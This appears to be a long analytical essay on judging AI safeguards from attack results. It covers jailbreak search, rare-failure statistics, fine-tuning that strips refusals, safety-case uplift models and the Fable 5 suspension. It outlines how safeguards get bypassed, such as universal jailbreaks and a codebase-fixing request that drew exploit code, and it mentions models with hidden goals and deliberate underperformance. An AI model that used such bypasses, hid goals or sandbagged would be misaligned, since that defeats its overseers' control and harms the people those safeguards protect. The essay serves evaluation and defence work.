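| The score is misleading | Read answers with good and bad scores, and try another score | Scores improve while the answers stay harmless, or a harmful answer scores badly |
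| The set of attacks is too narrow | Use other kinds of attack, including ones found on other models | Any of them succeeds |
| The model is safe | Rule out the other three as far as possible | None, which is why this is the hardest to establish |

Several of these checks come from image research and rely on the same reasoning. An attacker who gains steps, access or freedom can still do everything they could do before, so the best possible attack can't get worse. If the measured success rate falls, the attack is flawed. In image tests, many small steps should beat one big step, and an attack that uses the model's weights should do at least as well as one transferred from another model. An attacker who can change the image without limit should succeed every time.

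Language-model results can fail the same test. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' experiments on Qwen3-4B, ready-made templates that need no access to the model succeeded on more than twice as many requests as a gradient search with full access. The gradient search's low success rate was therefore weak evidence that the model was safe.

Running a search for more steps is a weaker check than it looks, because the search can stop improving either because it is stuck or because nothing is left to find. Trying new starting points helps to distinguish these cases.

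The unlimited attack doesn't carry over to text. A reasonable substitute is to run the whole test on a version of the model without safety training, where nearly every request should succeed. If many fail, the prompts, the software or the judge is faulty. This check can reveal a broken test but not a weak optimizer, because even a weak optimizer would succeed against a model that never refuses.

Planted flaws are a harder test. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents investigate a model trained to have a hidden goal. A single agent found the goal 13% of the time, and it often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic also reports that automated red teaming failed to uncover an objective planted in another model.

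Such detection rates show how much an empty search is worth. If h is the probability of a flaw before the search and d is the chance that the search finds it, then after an empty search

P(flaw) = h(1 − d) ÷ [h(1 − d) + 1 − h]

Suppose the probability that a model has a flaw is 50% before a search, and d is the chance that the search would find the flaw if it existed. A search that finds nothing lowers that probability to 47% if d is 13%, to 37% if d is 42%, and to 5% if d is 95%. The drop to 47% is barely worth reporting. The weak point is the estimate of d, because it comes from planted flaws, which may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

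### No failures in 1,000 random draws

Random testing supports a firmer but narrower conclusion than a failed search. Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 queries at random from a model's ordinary traffic and sees no failures. By the rule of three, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate on that traffic is below about 0.3%. The exact limit for n draws without a failure is the rate p at which (1 − p)^n equals 5%, which the rule approximates as 3 ÷ n. FAR.AI's leaderboard uses the same rule to set its price bound.

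A 0.3% upper limit on the failure rate still allows 3,000 failures a day in a model that answers a million queries a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million draws without a failure. The limit is also higher if the judge misses some failures. With a judge that catches only 76% of them, as FAR.AI's judges did with successful attacks, 1,000 draws with no detected failure put the limit at about 0.39%.

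The rule applies only to the distribution that the evaluator sampled from, so it doesn't cover inputs that an attacker chooses. It also doesn't apply to 1,000 prompts that an algorithm picked, because they are not a random sample. Even when requests are drawn at random, the limit holds only for the attack that the evaluator used. If 50 requests were treated as a random sample, zero successes would have put the second investigator's success rate on Claude below about 6%, but the first investigator reached 26% on the same model.

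### Forecasting from the worst results so far

A pass or fail throws away information, since a query that fails one time in 10,000 is more worrying than one that fails one time in a billion. Jones and colleagues therefore measure the probability p that each query produces the bad output. They can often calculate it from the model's own word probabilities. They convert it to a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

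which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the highest scores should often follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

with a negative. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The score that one query in n exceeds has S = 1 ÷ n, so

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) ÷ a

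In practice, −log p for the worst query, where p is the probability that it produces the bad output, shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose −log p is 12 for the worst query in 100 and 9 for the worst in 1,000, a factor of 0.75. These values correspond to probabilities of about 0.0006% and 0.012%, so the test looks reassuring. But the forecast is 6.75 for 10,000 queries, 5.06 for 100,000 and 3.80 for a million, where the worst query would produce the bad output about 2% of the time.

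The forecasts of the worst query in misuse tests were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The simpler method also underestimated the risk more often, 72% of the time against 34%. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku that sampled whole answers, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. These forecasts are good enough to warn a developer, but a figure such as "2%" is only a rough guide.

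The method assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues say that a beta test may satisfy this for ordinary use, but that attackers may adapt their queries. The forecast also can't predict a sudden failure, because it extends the trend in the test queries' scores. If one query in 50,000 contains a hidden trigger, a test of 1,000 queries has only a 2% chance of including one, and the other queries' scores may show no sign of it.

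### Estimating a probability without finding an example

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested methods for estimating how often random text would make a model produce a particular token. The models had only one, two or four layers. The true rates, which Wu and Hilton found by brute force with about 4.3 billion samples, lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, which is usually too few to detect such rare outputs by random sampling.

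Their more successful approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a new distribution q that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change:

P(rare output) = the mean, over inputs x from q, of [p(x) ÷ q(x)] if the output appears, and 0 if it doesn't

Suppose only one input causes the output, and it has a one in a million chance of being drawn from the original distribution p. If it is drawn from the search distribution q half the time, each hit counts for 0.000001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.000002. About half the draws are hits, so the mean over all draws is about one in a million, the correct probability. This weighting gives an estimate of how often the output occurs, which a list of successful attacks does not. But if the search never finds the input, the estimate is zero.

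To avoid this, Wu and Hilton also tried fitting a distribution to the model's internal activations and extending it to values they had not seen. One version splits each activation into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and pairs every first part with every second part, so 65,536 samples yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This version did worse than importance sampling but better than plain random sampling.

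It is worth trying to estimate the probability of a failure even when nobody can find an input that causes it. If a model output the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code of 256 bits, nobody could find an input that produces a chosen code. The probability that a random input produces that code would still be easy to estimate, because the codes behave as if they were random.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often gives an estimate of zero for the rarest outputs, while the recombining method tends to overestimate. Their alternative estimates the probability in stages. If one activation in ten passes the first threshold, one in ten of those passes the next, and so on through nine stages, the estimate is one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the staged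 method was the more accurate one on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted for much more, the recombining method could score better because it tends to overestimate, an error that a safety evaluator may well prefer.

All this work concerns single tokens from tiny models. Wu and Hilton's inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, which did not resemble real prompts. Nobody can yet use these methods to credibly estimate the chance that a leading model helps with a weapon.

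### Giving the evaluator more power than the attacker

Engineers test a structure with more weight than they expect it to carry. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) apply the same principle to language models in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, by letting the evaluator change a model's activations or weights. They trained Llama 3 8B with eight "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove hazardous knowledge, in this case of biology. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks on the input and six that tampered with the model. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores about 25%.

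| Model | Before attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

RR appeared to have removed nearly all the knowledge when tested only with input attacks, but fine-tuning (a short round of extra training) brought most of it back. Che and colleagues used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points. The training texts were biology papers, but a model can hardly learn that much from one step, so the knowledge was almost certainly still there. TAR resisted best, but the model had also lost much of its ability to write fluently, which makes the resistance unimpressive.

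Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of 65 models, a count that includes several stages of each unlearning method. It did at least as well as a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of the 65. Che and colleagues therefore treat fine-tuning results as a cautious estimate of what unknown input attacks might achieve.

The worst result an evaluator finds by tampering with a model is not a guaranteed upper bound on what prompts can achieve, as the five exceptions show. The true worst case with tampering is at least as bad as the true worst case without it, because an evaluator who may change the model can also leave it alone and send any prompt. But a search finds only a lower bound on the worst case with tampering, and that bound can fall short of what a clever prompt achieves. The evidence also comes from versions of one small model.

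Tampering can also overstate the risk. Someone who can only send prompts to a hosted model can't retrain it, and no prompt may be able to recover the knowledge that fine-tuning does. Longer training can also teach the model things it never knew. For a hosted model, finding no failure under tampering is therefore more informative than finding one, provided that the evaluator tampered competently and the model still works normally.

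Attackers can fine-tune an open-weight model, so a test without fine-tuning understates the risk. OpenAI included fine-tuning in its tests of the open model gpt-oss before releasing it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to build such a model from scratch. The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero with little loss of ability. They then trained it further on biology, with access to a web browser, and on hacking challenges.

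The biology version scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3, a closed model of the time, on one of OpenAI's own four biology tests and lower on the other three. OpenAI had placed o3 below its "High" risk level, the point where a model gives novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. The hacking version improved so little on professional-level challenges that the change could be noise. Without hints, every model tested scored 0% on simulated networks. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues found that most of the hacking failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management, which training on hacking didn't fix.

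Weak results after such training are better evidence of a model's limits than a failed jailbreak, because they suggest that the ability was missing and not merely suppressed. They still don't establish an upper limit on what the model can do. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues list several ways their attempt may have fallen short, including small training sets, simple tools and no retraining on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Because the weights are public, attackers can also try again with better methods for as long as copies exist.

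The study may make gpt-oss look worse than it was, because the team compared a fine-tuned, worst-case version of it with rival open models that they had not fine-tuned.

### What a proof can cover

Only certification gives a true upper bound on how badly a model can fail. A common technique covers all allowed inputs at once by tracking ranges of values. For example, if an input can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the program computes the range of possible values after each step of the network. The proof succeeds if the final range contains no failure.

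The ranges quickly become too wide. Suppose a network computes x − x, which is always 0. A program that uses only the range of each term, 0 to 1, gets a range of −1 to 1 for the answer. This excess width builds up from layer to layer, so in a large network the final range can include failing outputs that no input produces. A failed proof, like a failed attack, therefore leaves open whether the model is safe.

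For text, defining what the attacker may do is a further problem. Erase-and-check, a technique from 2023, handles one narrow case, in which the attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request. A filter checks the full prompt and the 20 shorter versions made by erasing one to 20 tokens from the end, and blocks the prompt if it flags any of them. One of those 21 versions must be the original request, so if the filter flags that request on its own, no suffix of up to 20 tokens can get it through.

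The proof is complete and requires no search, but it doesn't cover requests that the attacker rewords, translates or splits into harmless-looking parts. Extra checks also cause more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts and the errors are independent, running 21 checks blocks about 19% of them. If the attacker can scatter the 20 tokens anywhere in a 120-token prompt, there are about 3 × 10^22 ways to choose which 20 to erase.

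The guarantee also depends on what the filter classifies as harmful. Because harm has no precise definition, nobody can prove that a model will never help someone build a weapon.

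## How attack results enter a safety case

A developer who can't prove that a model is safe enough has to argue from incomplete evidence. A safety case sets out that argument so that other people can check each step, and the nuclear, aviation and rail industries already use them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. Arguments break a broad top-level claim, such as "this system poses no unacceptable cyber risk", into narrower claims until each is specific enough for evidence to support it. The template also lists defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence.

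An attack result can be evidence or a defeater. Its role depends on whether the developer argues that the model lacks a dangerous ability or that safeguards keep people from using it.

### Missing ability or working safeguards

Goemans and colleagues apply the first argument, which they call an inability argument, to hacking. They start with the easiest ways a model could help cause harm, such as helping a non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. They turn each one into hacking puzzles and test whether the model lets people at one skill level perform like people at the next. A model that can't help with the easiest attacks probably can't help with harder ones.

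A jailbreak matters little to an inability argument, because it can't bring out a dangerous ability the model doesn't have. But refusals can hide an ability, so the evaluator has to get past them before measuring anything. Attack search is one way to do this, and fine-tuning is often more thorough. The developer can also provide a version with no safeguards, as OpenAI did when SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra's knowledge of biology. An attack that produces a higher score than the evaluator had measured is a defeater for the inability claim.

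Inability arguments weaken as models improve. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, confidence should fall as test scores approach the danger threshold. Near the threshold, a small error in the test or the threshold could change the conclusion, and a model might be underperforming on purpose.

The developer then has to argue that safeguards keep the ability out of reach. (Even this argument needs an inability claim, for example that the model can't cause the harm without a malicious user.) Attack results are central to this argument because they show how hard the safeguards are to evade, but they don't show how hard evasion needs to be. The AI Security Institute's post *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* raises this problem and summarises a worked answer by the institute's researchers and outside collaborators.

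### From harmful requests to evasion times

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The novice works alone, has little relevant experience and can spend less than $30,000. A serious attempt takes more than two weeks. The developer wants to show that the assistant adds less than some threshold T to the expected harm.

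Experts first write a set of harmful requests that covers every stage of an attempt to cause harm, in the proportions a real attacker would need. The team that builds the safeguards doesn't see the requests, so it can't tune the safeguards to the test. If the real requests are too dangerous to show to testers, the developer can use safer substitutes but has to justify the swap.

A red team of contractors and bounty hunters then tries to get the requests answered. Testers may reword requests, split them up, start with the easiest ones or buy a jailbreak on the black market. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected assistant would give). Testers can submit an answer every five minutes and see its score, which makes their job easier than a real attacker's. The developer pays testers for success and makes sure none of them owns shares in the company.

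Each tester's results form a curve of the number of requests fulfilled against time spent evading the safeguards. Suppose a tester gets the first answer after 20 hours, the fifth after 50 and the twentieth after 60. An attack success rate would count only the 20 answers, but the curve also shows a sudden rise at the end, which suggests that the tester has found a jailbreak that works on almost anything.

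The developer tests account bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would have less time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer leaves accounts open, tells testers when they would have lost one, and adds the time it would take to replace the account to the tester's total. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust that time for illegal methods the team can't try. If a new account takes 30 hours and a tester would have lost two accounts, the developer adds 60 hours.

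Patching causes a different problem. The imagined developer retrains the safeguards every 24 hours on newly found jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice can use only about three answers a day, but a tester with a universal jailbreak could finish the whole set of requests before the next update. The developer therefore also updates the safeguards during the test whenever a tester has had three requests fulfilled. If testers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer can edit each one into several variants and give them to different testers, to get more chances to see whether patching works.

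### Turning evasion time into risk

To convert these times into risk, Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model. Uplift here means the expected damage that the assistant adds. They start with the risk if nobody had the assistant:

baseline risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

R(none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, and f(t) describes how long people keep trying. The chance that an attempt of length t succeeds without the assistant is p_none(t). (The published equation has p_pre, the chance of success with an unprotected assistant, but the paper's own definitions require p_none.) The risk with the protected assistant has the same form, and the uplift is the difference:

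R(post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

U = R(post) − R(none)

The red team's results enter through p_post. If a novice makes Q requests per week, r requests take r ÷ Q weeks without safeguards. Evading the safeguards for those requests takes a further E(r) weeks. Then

p_post(r ÷ Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r ÷ Q)

Novices make the same progress as they would with an unprotected assistant, but more slowly. Because people give up after a while, slower progress means fewer of them succeed.

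As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are ten attempts a year, and each success causes $1 billion in damage. Half the attempts last 10 weeks and half last 30. Each week of work adds 0.02 percentage points to the chance of success without the assistant, and 0.2 points with an assistant that has no safeguards. A novice makes ten requests a week and spends 16 hours getting each one past the safeguards. This adds 160 hours, or four working weeks, so progress that would take one week without safeguards takes five.

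| Situation | Success in 10 weeks | Success in 30 weeks | Expected damage per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.2% | 0.6% | $40 million | None |
| Assistant without safeguards | 2% | 6% | $400 million | $360 million |
| Safeguards that cost 16 hours per request | 0.4% | 1.2% | $80 million | $40 million |
| Same safeguards, shared universal jailbreak | 2% | 6% | $400 million | $360 million |

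If the threshold is $60 million a year, the protected assistant passes. A universal jailbreak that everyone can copy cuts the evasion time to almost nothing, so the last row matches the row for an assistant without safeguards.

The developer can also underestimate the risk by averaging novices' times before putting them into the model. Suppose nine novices in ten need 16 hours per request and the tenth has a jailbreak that takes no time. The average is 14.4 hours, and the model then gives an uplift of about $47 million, which passes. But calculating the risk for each group and then averaging gives $72 million, which fails. Clymer and colleagues avoid this mistake by treating E(r) as a probability distribution over possible times.

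At the other extreme, their formula underestimates the damage. If getting each request past the safeguards took 80 hours, the expected damage in the example would come out at about $19 million a year, less than half the figure with no assistant. The assistant would seem to make the world safer, because the formula assumes novices would keep jailbreaking for months instead of giving up and working without help. The developer should therefore set p_post to at least p_none.

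The largest uncertainty comes from the experts' guesses rather than the attack results. If the experts had guessed 20 attempts a year instead of ten, the uplift would be $80 million and the same safeguards would fail. Goemans and colleagues avoid numerical risk thresholds because they think nobody can yet evaluate them reliably for advanced AI. Clymer and colleagues concede that they use a toy model with very uncertain inputs, but they think it is generally better than having no model. That seems right if the developer uses the model to find out which guesses matter, but much less so if the developer quotes its output as the risk.

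### When a jailbreak spreads

The risk rises gradually to the level in the last row, because people need time to use a new jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues simulated this delay. In their simulation, attempts start at random times, and once a universal jailbreak appears, anyone partway through an attempt continues at the faster, unprotected rate. With their illustrative inputs, the risk took three months to cross the threshold.

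They use the delay to justify three policies. The developer releases the assistant only if its estimated risk is below the threshold, keeps testing the safeguards after release, and corrects a dangerous deployment within one month. The correction may be a better safeguard or, in an extreme case, restricted access. The tests after release include searches of social media and black markets, where a novice might find someone else's jailbreak.

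In the invented example, a novice who has worked for ten weeks against the safeguards has a 0.4% chance of success. After four more weeks, the chance is 0.56% if the safeguards hold and 1.2% if the novice has the jailbreak. A fix at the end of the month slows further progress but doesn't undo what the novice has already gained.

Clymer and colleagues say that the one-month limit is arbitrary and depends on the threat. The limit also relies on the assumption that a novice benefits from only a few answers a day. Someone with a universal jailbreak might ask every question in one afternoon and save the answers, so a patch the next morning would come too late. This would work for questions the novice can plan in advance, but much less well for problems that come up during the work. Clymer and colleagues accept that their approach is hard to justify for harms that need only a few requests, and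 they leave harms that follow within days as an open problem.

The simulation also assumes, optimistically, that news of a jailbreak doesn't lead more people to make an attempt. The developer can only start fixing a jailbreak after learning about it, so one that circulates privately may go unpatched for much longer than a month.

### Where the results fit in the argument

The full case has one main claim, that the assistant doesn't raise the risk above T, and three claims that support it. Clymer and colleagues label them C0 to C3:

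| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| C1: The assistant can exceed T only by helping novices along the pathway studied | Tests of dangerous abilities and expert judgement |
| C2: The safeguards and policies keep the risk from that pathway below T | The three claims below |
| C2.1: The developer corrects a dangerous deployment within a month | The developer's written policies |
| C2.2: The tests don't understate the risk over the coming month | The request set, red-team curves, ban test, uplift model and simulation |
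| C2.3: The estimated risk for the coming month is below T | The result of the calculation |
| C3: The safeguards stay in place | The developer's commitments |

Attack results bear directly only on C2.2 and C2.3. If the assistant can also help trained scientists, C1 may be false, and the safety case would then fail even if every attack by a red team standing in for novices had failed. A low-effort universal jailbreak can defeat C2.3 on its own.

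C2.2 requires that the safeguards in the test be no stronger than those in use, and that the model behave the same way in both settings. The testers must also be more skilled on average than novices, at least as well equipped, and properly motivated. The comparison with novices is the weakest assumption, because a novice can copy the work of the best jailbreaker on the internet. Clymer and colleagues rely on continued testing to catch such copying, so their safety case depends heavily on the developer noticing it quickly.

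### Whether automated search can replace the red team

Automated search is well suited to some of the red team's work. Clymer and colleagues worry that testers will get bored, and suggest dropping contractors who do much worse than the others. Boredom doesn't affect an automated search, and the developer can repeat the search after every update to see whether an old weakness has returned. It could also generate the variants of a jailbreak that the patching test needs.

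The uplift model takes a novice's hours as input, and machine hours don't convert into them at any fixed rate. If a search takes 100 hours on one machine, 100 machines running independent searches might find the same jailbreak in about an hour. The novice may also need weeks to get the software working, or no time at all if somebody publishes the result. For Boundary Point Jailbreaking, counting the months of development would greatly overestimate a novice's effort once the attack is public, while counting only the few hundred dollars in queries would underestimate it as long as the attack is secret.

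It is better to let human testers use automated search as a tool. Clymer and colleagues already let testers use other AI models, so the developer can count the hours and money each tester spends setting up and running a search. The developer should also run a separate search with a much larger budget to find out whether a universal jailbreak exists. If the search finds one, the developer has to calculate the risk as if novices will get it. If it finds none, the result supports the safety case only to the extent that the search has succeeded at finding known flaws.

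Automated search can't replace the test of account bans, which depends on identity checks and what people will do to get around them. It also can't show how many weeks a person will keep trying. Clymer and colleagues also forbid training on the red team's attacks except through the normal patching process. This rule would exclude a search that the developer trains against, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red.

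### The $14,200 bound and the $30,000 novice

FAR.AI's leaderboard gives a lower bound of about $14,200 on the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The novice that Clymer and colleagues describe can spend up to $30,000, so a developer can't argue from these figures alone that a jailbreak would cost too much for a novice.

The figures don't support that argument, because $14,200 is less than half of $30,000. Suppose the true average cost is right at the bound and every dollar spent has the same chance of success. Someone who spends $30,000 then finds a jailbreak with probability

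1 − e^(−30,000 ÷ 14,200) ≈ 88%

The true cost may be far higher, but showing that a $30,000 search has less than a 5% chance of success would require a lower bound of about $585,000. FAR.AI ran 1,000 random combinations, and the same method would require roughly 41,000 without a success to establish that bound.

Even a much larger test of this kind would cover only part of the claim, because it would leave out attacks that adapt to the model's answers. Timm and colleagues say that for anyone without FAR.AI's software, the cost is useful for comparing models but isn't an actual price. They didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate. The bound is also in dollars, while the uplift model needs evasion time.

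The leaderboard's low prices are much more useful in a safety case. If a novice can find a universal jailbreak for a few hundred dollars, as FAR.AI estimates for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in most domains, a developer can't credibly claim that finding one costs more than $30,000. The developer would have to rely on something else, such as account bans, fast patching or the model's lack of dangerous abilities.

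### Towards a common standard

Clymer and colleagues built their case on the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, which recommends five steps:

1. State what the safeguards have to prevent, and ideally which attackers they have to stop.
2. List the safeguards, including those that block harmful answers, those that keep attackers out and those that maintain the others over time.
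3. Collect evidence that they work.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

The institute accepts human red teaming, fixed tests and automated attacks as evidence in the third step, and wants third parties to collect or review some of that evidence. The steps make it harder for a developer to run a convenient test first and decide afterwards what it proved. They don't set a passing threshold, so two developers could follow all five steps and accept very different levels of risk.

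In June 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation known as GovAI, proposed more uniform reporting for one domain. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations to developers:

1. Report results on shared benchmarks for each type of biological risk, along with how often the safeguards block harmless requests.
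2. Report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how capable the model is when they do.
3. Assess the safeguards separately for each major way of offering the model.
4. Specify how the safeguards will get stronger as the model gives more biological uplift.
5. Report how new findings change the assessment.
6. Give vetted researchers access to abilities that other users can't have.
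7. Add other oversight wherever those researchers face weaker restrictions.

The second recommendation would fill a gap in most attack studies, which count jailbreaks without measuring how well the jailbroken model performs. Clymer and colleagues partly fill this gap by grading each answer against the unprotected assistant's answer.

The third recommendation matters because an attack result applies only to the version the evaluator attacked. A model may have strong filters in a public app and weaker ones in a programme for vetted biologists, so evaluators can learn little about the programme from a failed attack on the app. GovAI's later report on European rules, *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, finds that such programmes get less consistent attention than ordinary releases.

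GovAI also says that current tests concentrate on the model's own safeguards and don't cover all the others, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches a way to combine the results for every layer of safeguards into a "safeguard level", to help people judge whether a deployment can withstand a given kind of attacker. Safeguard levels would be easier to compare between developers than damage estimates, which depend on each developer's guesses about how many people will try. But a single level could also obscure a weak layer if the others are strong, so developers would still need to publish the attack results for each layer.

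## Whether attack results should decide a release

A safety case sets out how attack results bear on a model's risk, but someone still has to decide whether to release the model. Some people want any model that fails an attack test to be blocked from release. A developer that has spent months on a model has a strong incentive to explain away a bad result, and a rule fixed in advance makes that harder. Finding a jailbreak is also much stronger evidence that a model is unsafe than a failed search is that it is safe.

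Others would weigh attack results alongside everything else that affects the risk, rather than block a release because of a jailbreak alone. A jailbreak does little damage if the model lacks dangerous abilities, if the developer bans the user within an hour, or if a search engine gives the same help.

Still others expect attackers to break every model eventually, so they would use the results mainly to repair flaws and decide what to monitor after release. They care more about how quickly developers repair a flaw than about whether testers found it before or after release.

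### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government acted much as a blocking rule would require. Anthropic released one model in two versions on June 9. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a small group of cyberdefenders. Three days later, the government barred all foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone.

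An attack result almost certainly contributed to the US government's order to suspend access to Fable 5. The government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the order came after the government learned of a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed the safeguards and had Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, also attributes the export controls to this technique.

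The technique Anthropic described was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and nothing in the description suggests an automated search. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, but this one narrow result apparently outweighed all of that testing.

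Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Its better argument was that all eight other models it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from that finding, but it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. That figure covers one known technique and is weak evidence about any other. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the new safeguards and the ones in place when the government suspended the model, and considered both extraordinarily strong.

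### What a pass mark would have to specify

A release rule that allowed no jailbreaks would rule out every leading model. By late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and Anthropic expects that people will eventually find more. A workable rule therefore has to tolerate jailbreaks that take more than a certain amount of resources. That amount depends on the attacker, since a criminal gang may easily have resources that a lone novice lacks.

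The rule also has to specify how much effort testers must make. Suppose a universal jailbreak takes an average of 1,000 hours to find, with the same chance of success in every hour. A 100-hour test misses it about 90% of the time, and a 3,000-hour test about 5% of the time. A developer that sets its own testing budget can nearly choose the result, and a strict pass mark gives it a reason to test less.

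Two serious tests of the same model can also give conflicting results. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in FAR.AI's June and July tests, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported in early August that a universal jailbreak had got the model to help with cyberattacks.

People disagree about what counts as a failure. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that shortly after the model's launch, a hacker announced a jailbreak and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real one. If attack results were to decide releases under a binding rule, someone other than the developer or the hacker would have to judge whether an attack had succeeded.

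FAR.AI avoids some of these problems by setting a low standard. Its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, covers attacks that other developers already defend against in their own products. Any competent developer should be able to meet it, so it wouldn't block every release. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require it of the models they buy. Developers will train against a published standard, but that is partly the purpose of a minimum standard. FAR.AI also withheld some attacks, which it could use to check whether a developer has fixed a weakness or only the published examples of it.

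The blocking rule is most defensible when a model with dangerous abilities fails against attacks its competitors stopped long ago. Such a model shouldn't go on sale, whatever other arguments its developer makes for releasing it. But passing this test isn't a reason to release a model.

### Comparing a jailbreak with other available help

Anthropic defended Fable 5 by pointing to what weaker models could already do. Its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, includes this comparison in the score. According to Anthropic, graders rate much the same things as on the Frontier Model Forum's scale (added capability, breadth and ease of use), plus how easily someone could find the jailbreak. The ratings add up to a level from 0 to 4, which graders may raise but not lower.

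A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets level 0, however widely it works. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model discover the flaw at that time would have been serious, but today it would get level 0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

Scoring a jailbreak by how much help it adds beyond what attackers can get elsewhere is sensible for one developer deciding about one model, since withdrawing the model does little good if equal help is available from others. It works badly as a rule for the whole industry, because one careless release lowers the score of similar jailbreaks on every other model, and each developer can then use the others' models to justify keeping its own available. FAR.AI expects that an attacker refused by one model will try several more, so everyone's security depends on the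 weakest models attackers can reach.

A fixed baseline would prevent this slide. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, quotes two examples. OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological capability measures the model's help against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's compares expected harm with a world without generative AI. Both baselines apply to a model's abilities, not jailbreaks, but a jailbreak scale could use them too. Developers could compare a jailbroken model with today's tools to decide how urgently to repair the jailbreak, and with a fixed baseline to decide whether the model is fit for release.

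### What refusing too much costs

A release rule also has to count the harmless requests that safeguards block. For Fable 5, Anthropic set its cyber classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would slip through. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that under 5% of sessions triggered any safeguard.

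Because most users are innocent, even a modest trigger rate mostly affects harmless sessions. If the safeguards triggered in 4% of sessions and one session in 10,000 was malicious, at least 99.75% of the affected sessions would be harmless. Those users still got an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, so they usually got a worse answer rather than none. In cybersecurity, though, those users include people trying to fix the flaws that attackers exploit.

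The classifier that helped end the June suspension flagged an even larger number of harmless coding requests. In August, by contrast, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% while still barring fields such as virology and toxicology, as Constantin reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic had evidently concluded that most of the blocking was unnecessary. Loosening a filter this much is also a release decision, so the developer should repeat the attack tests first.

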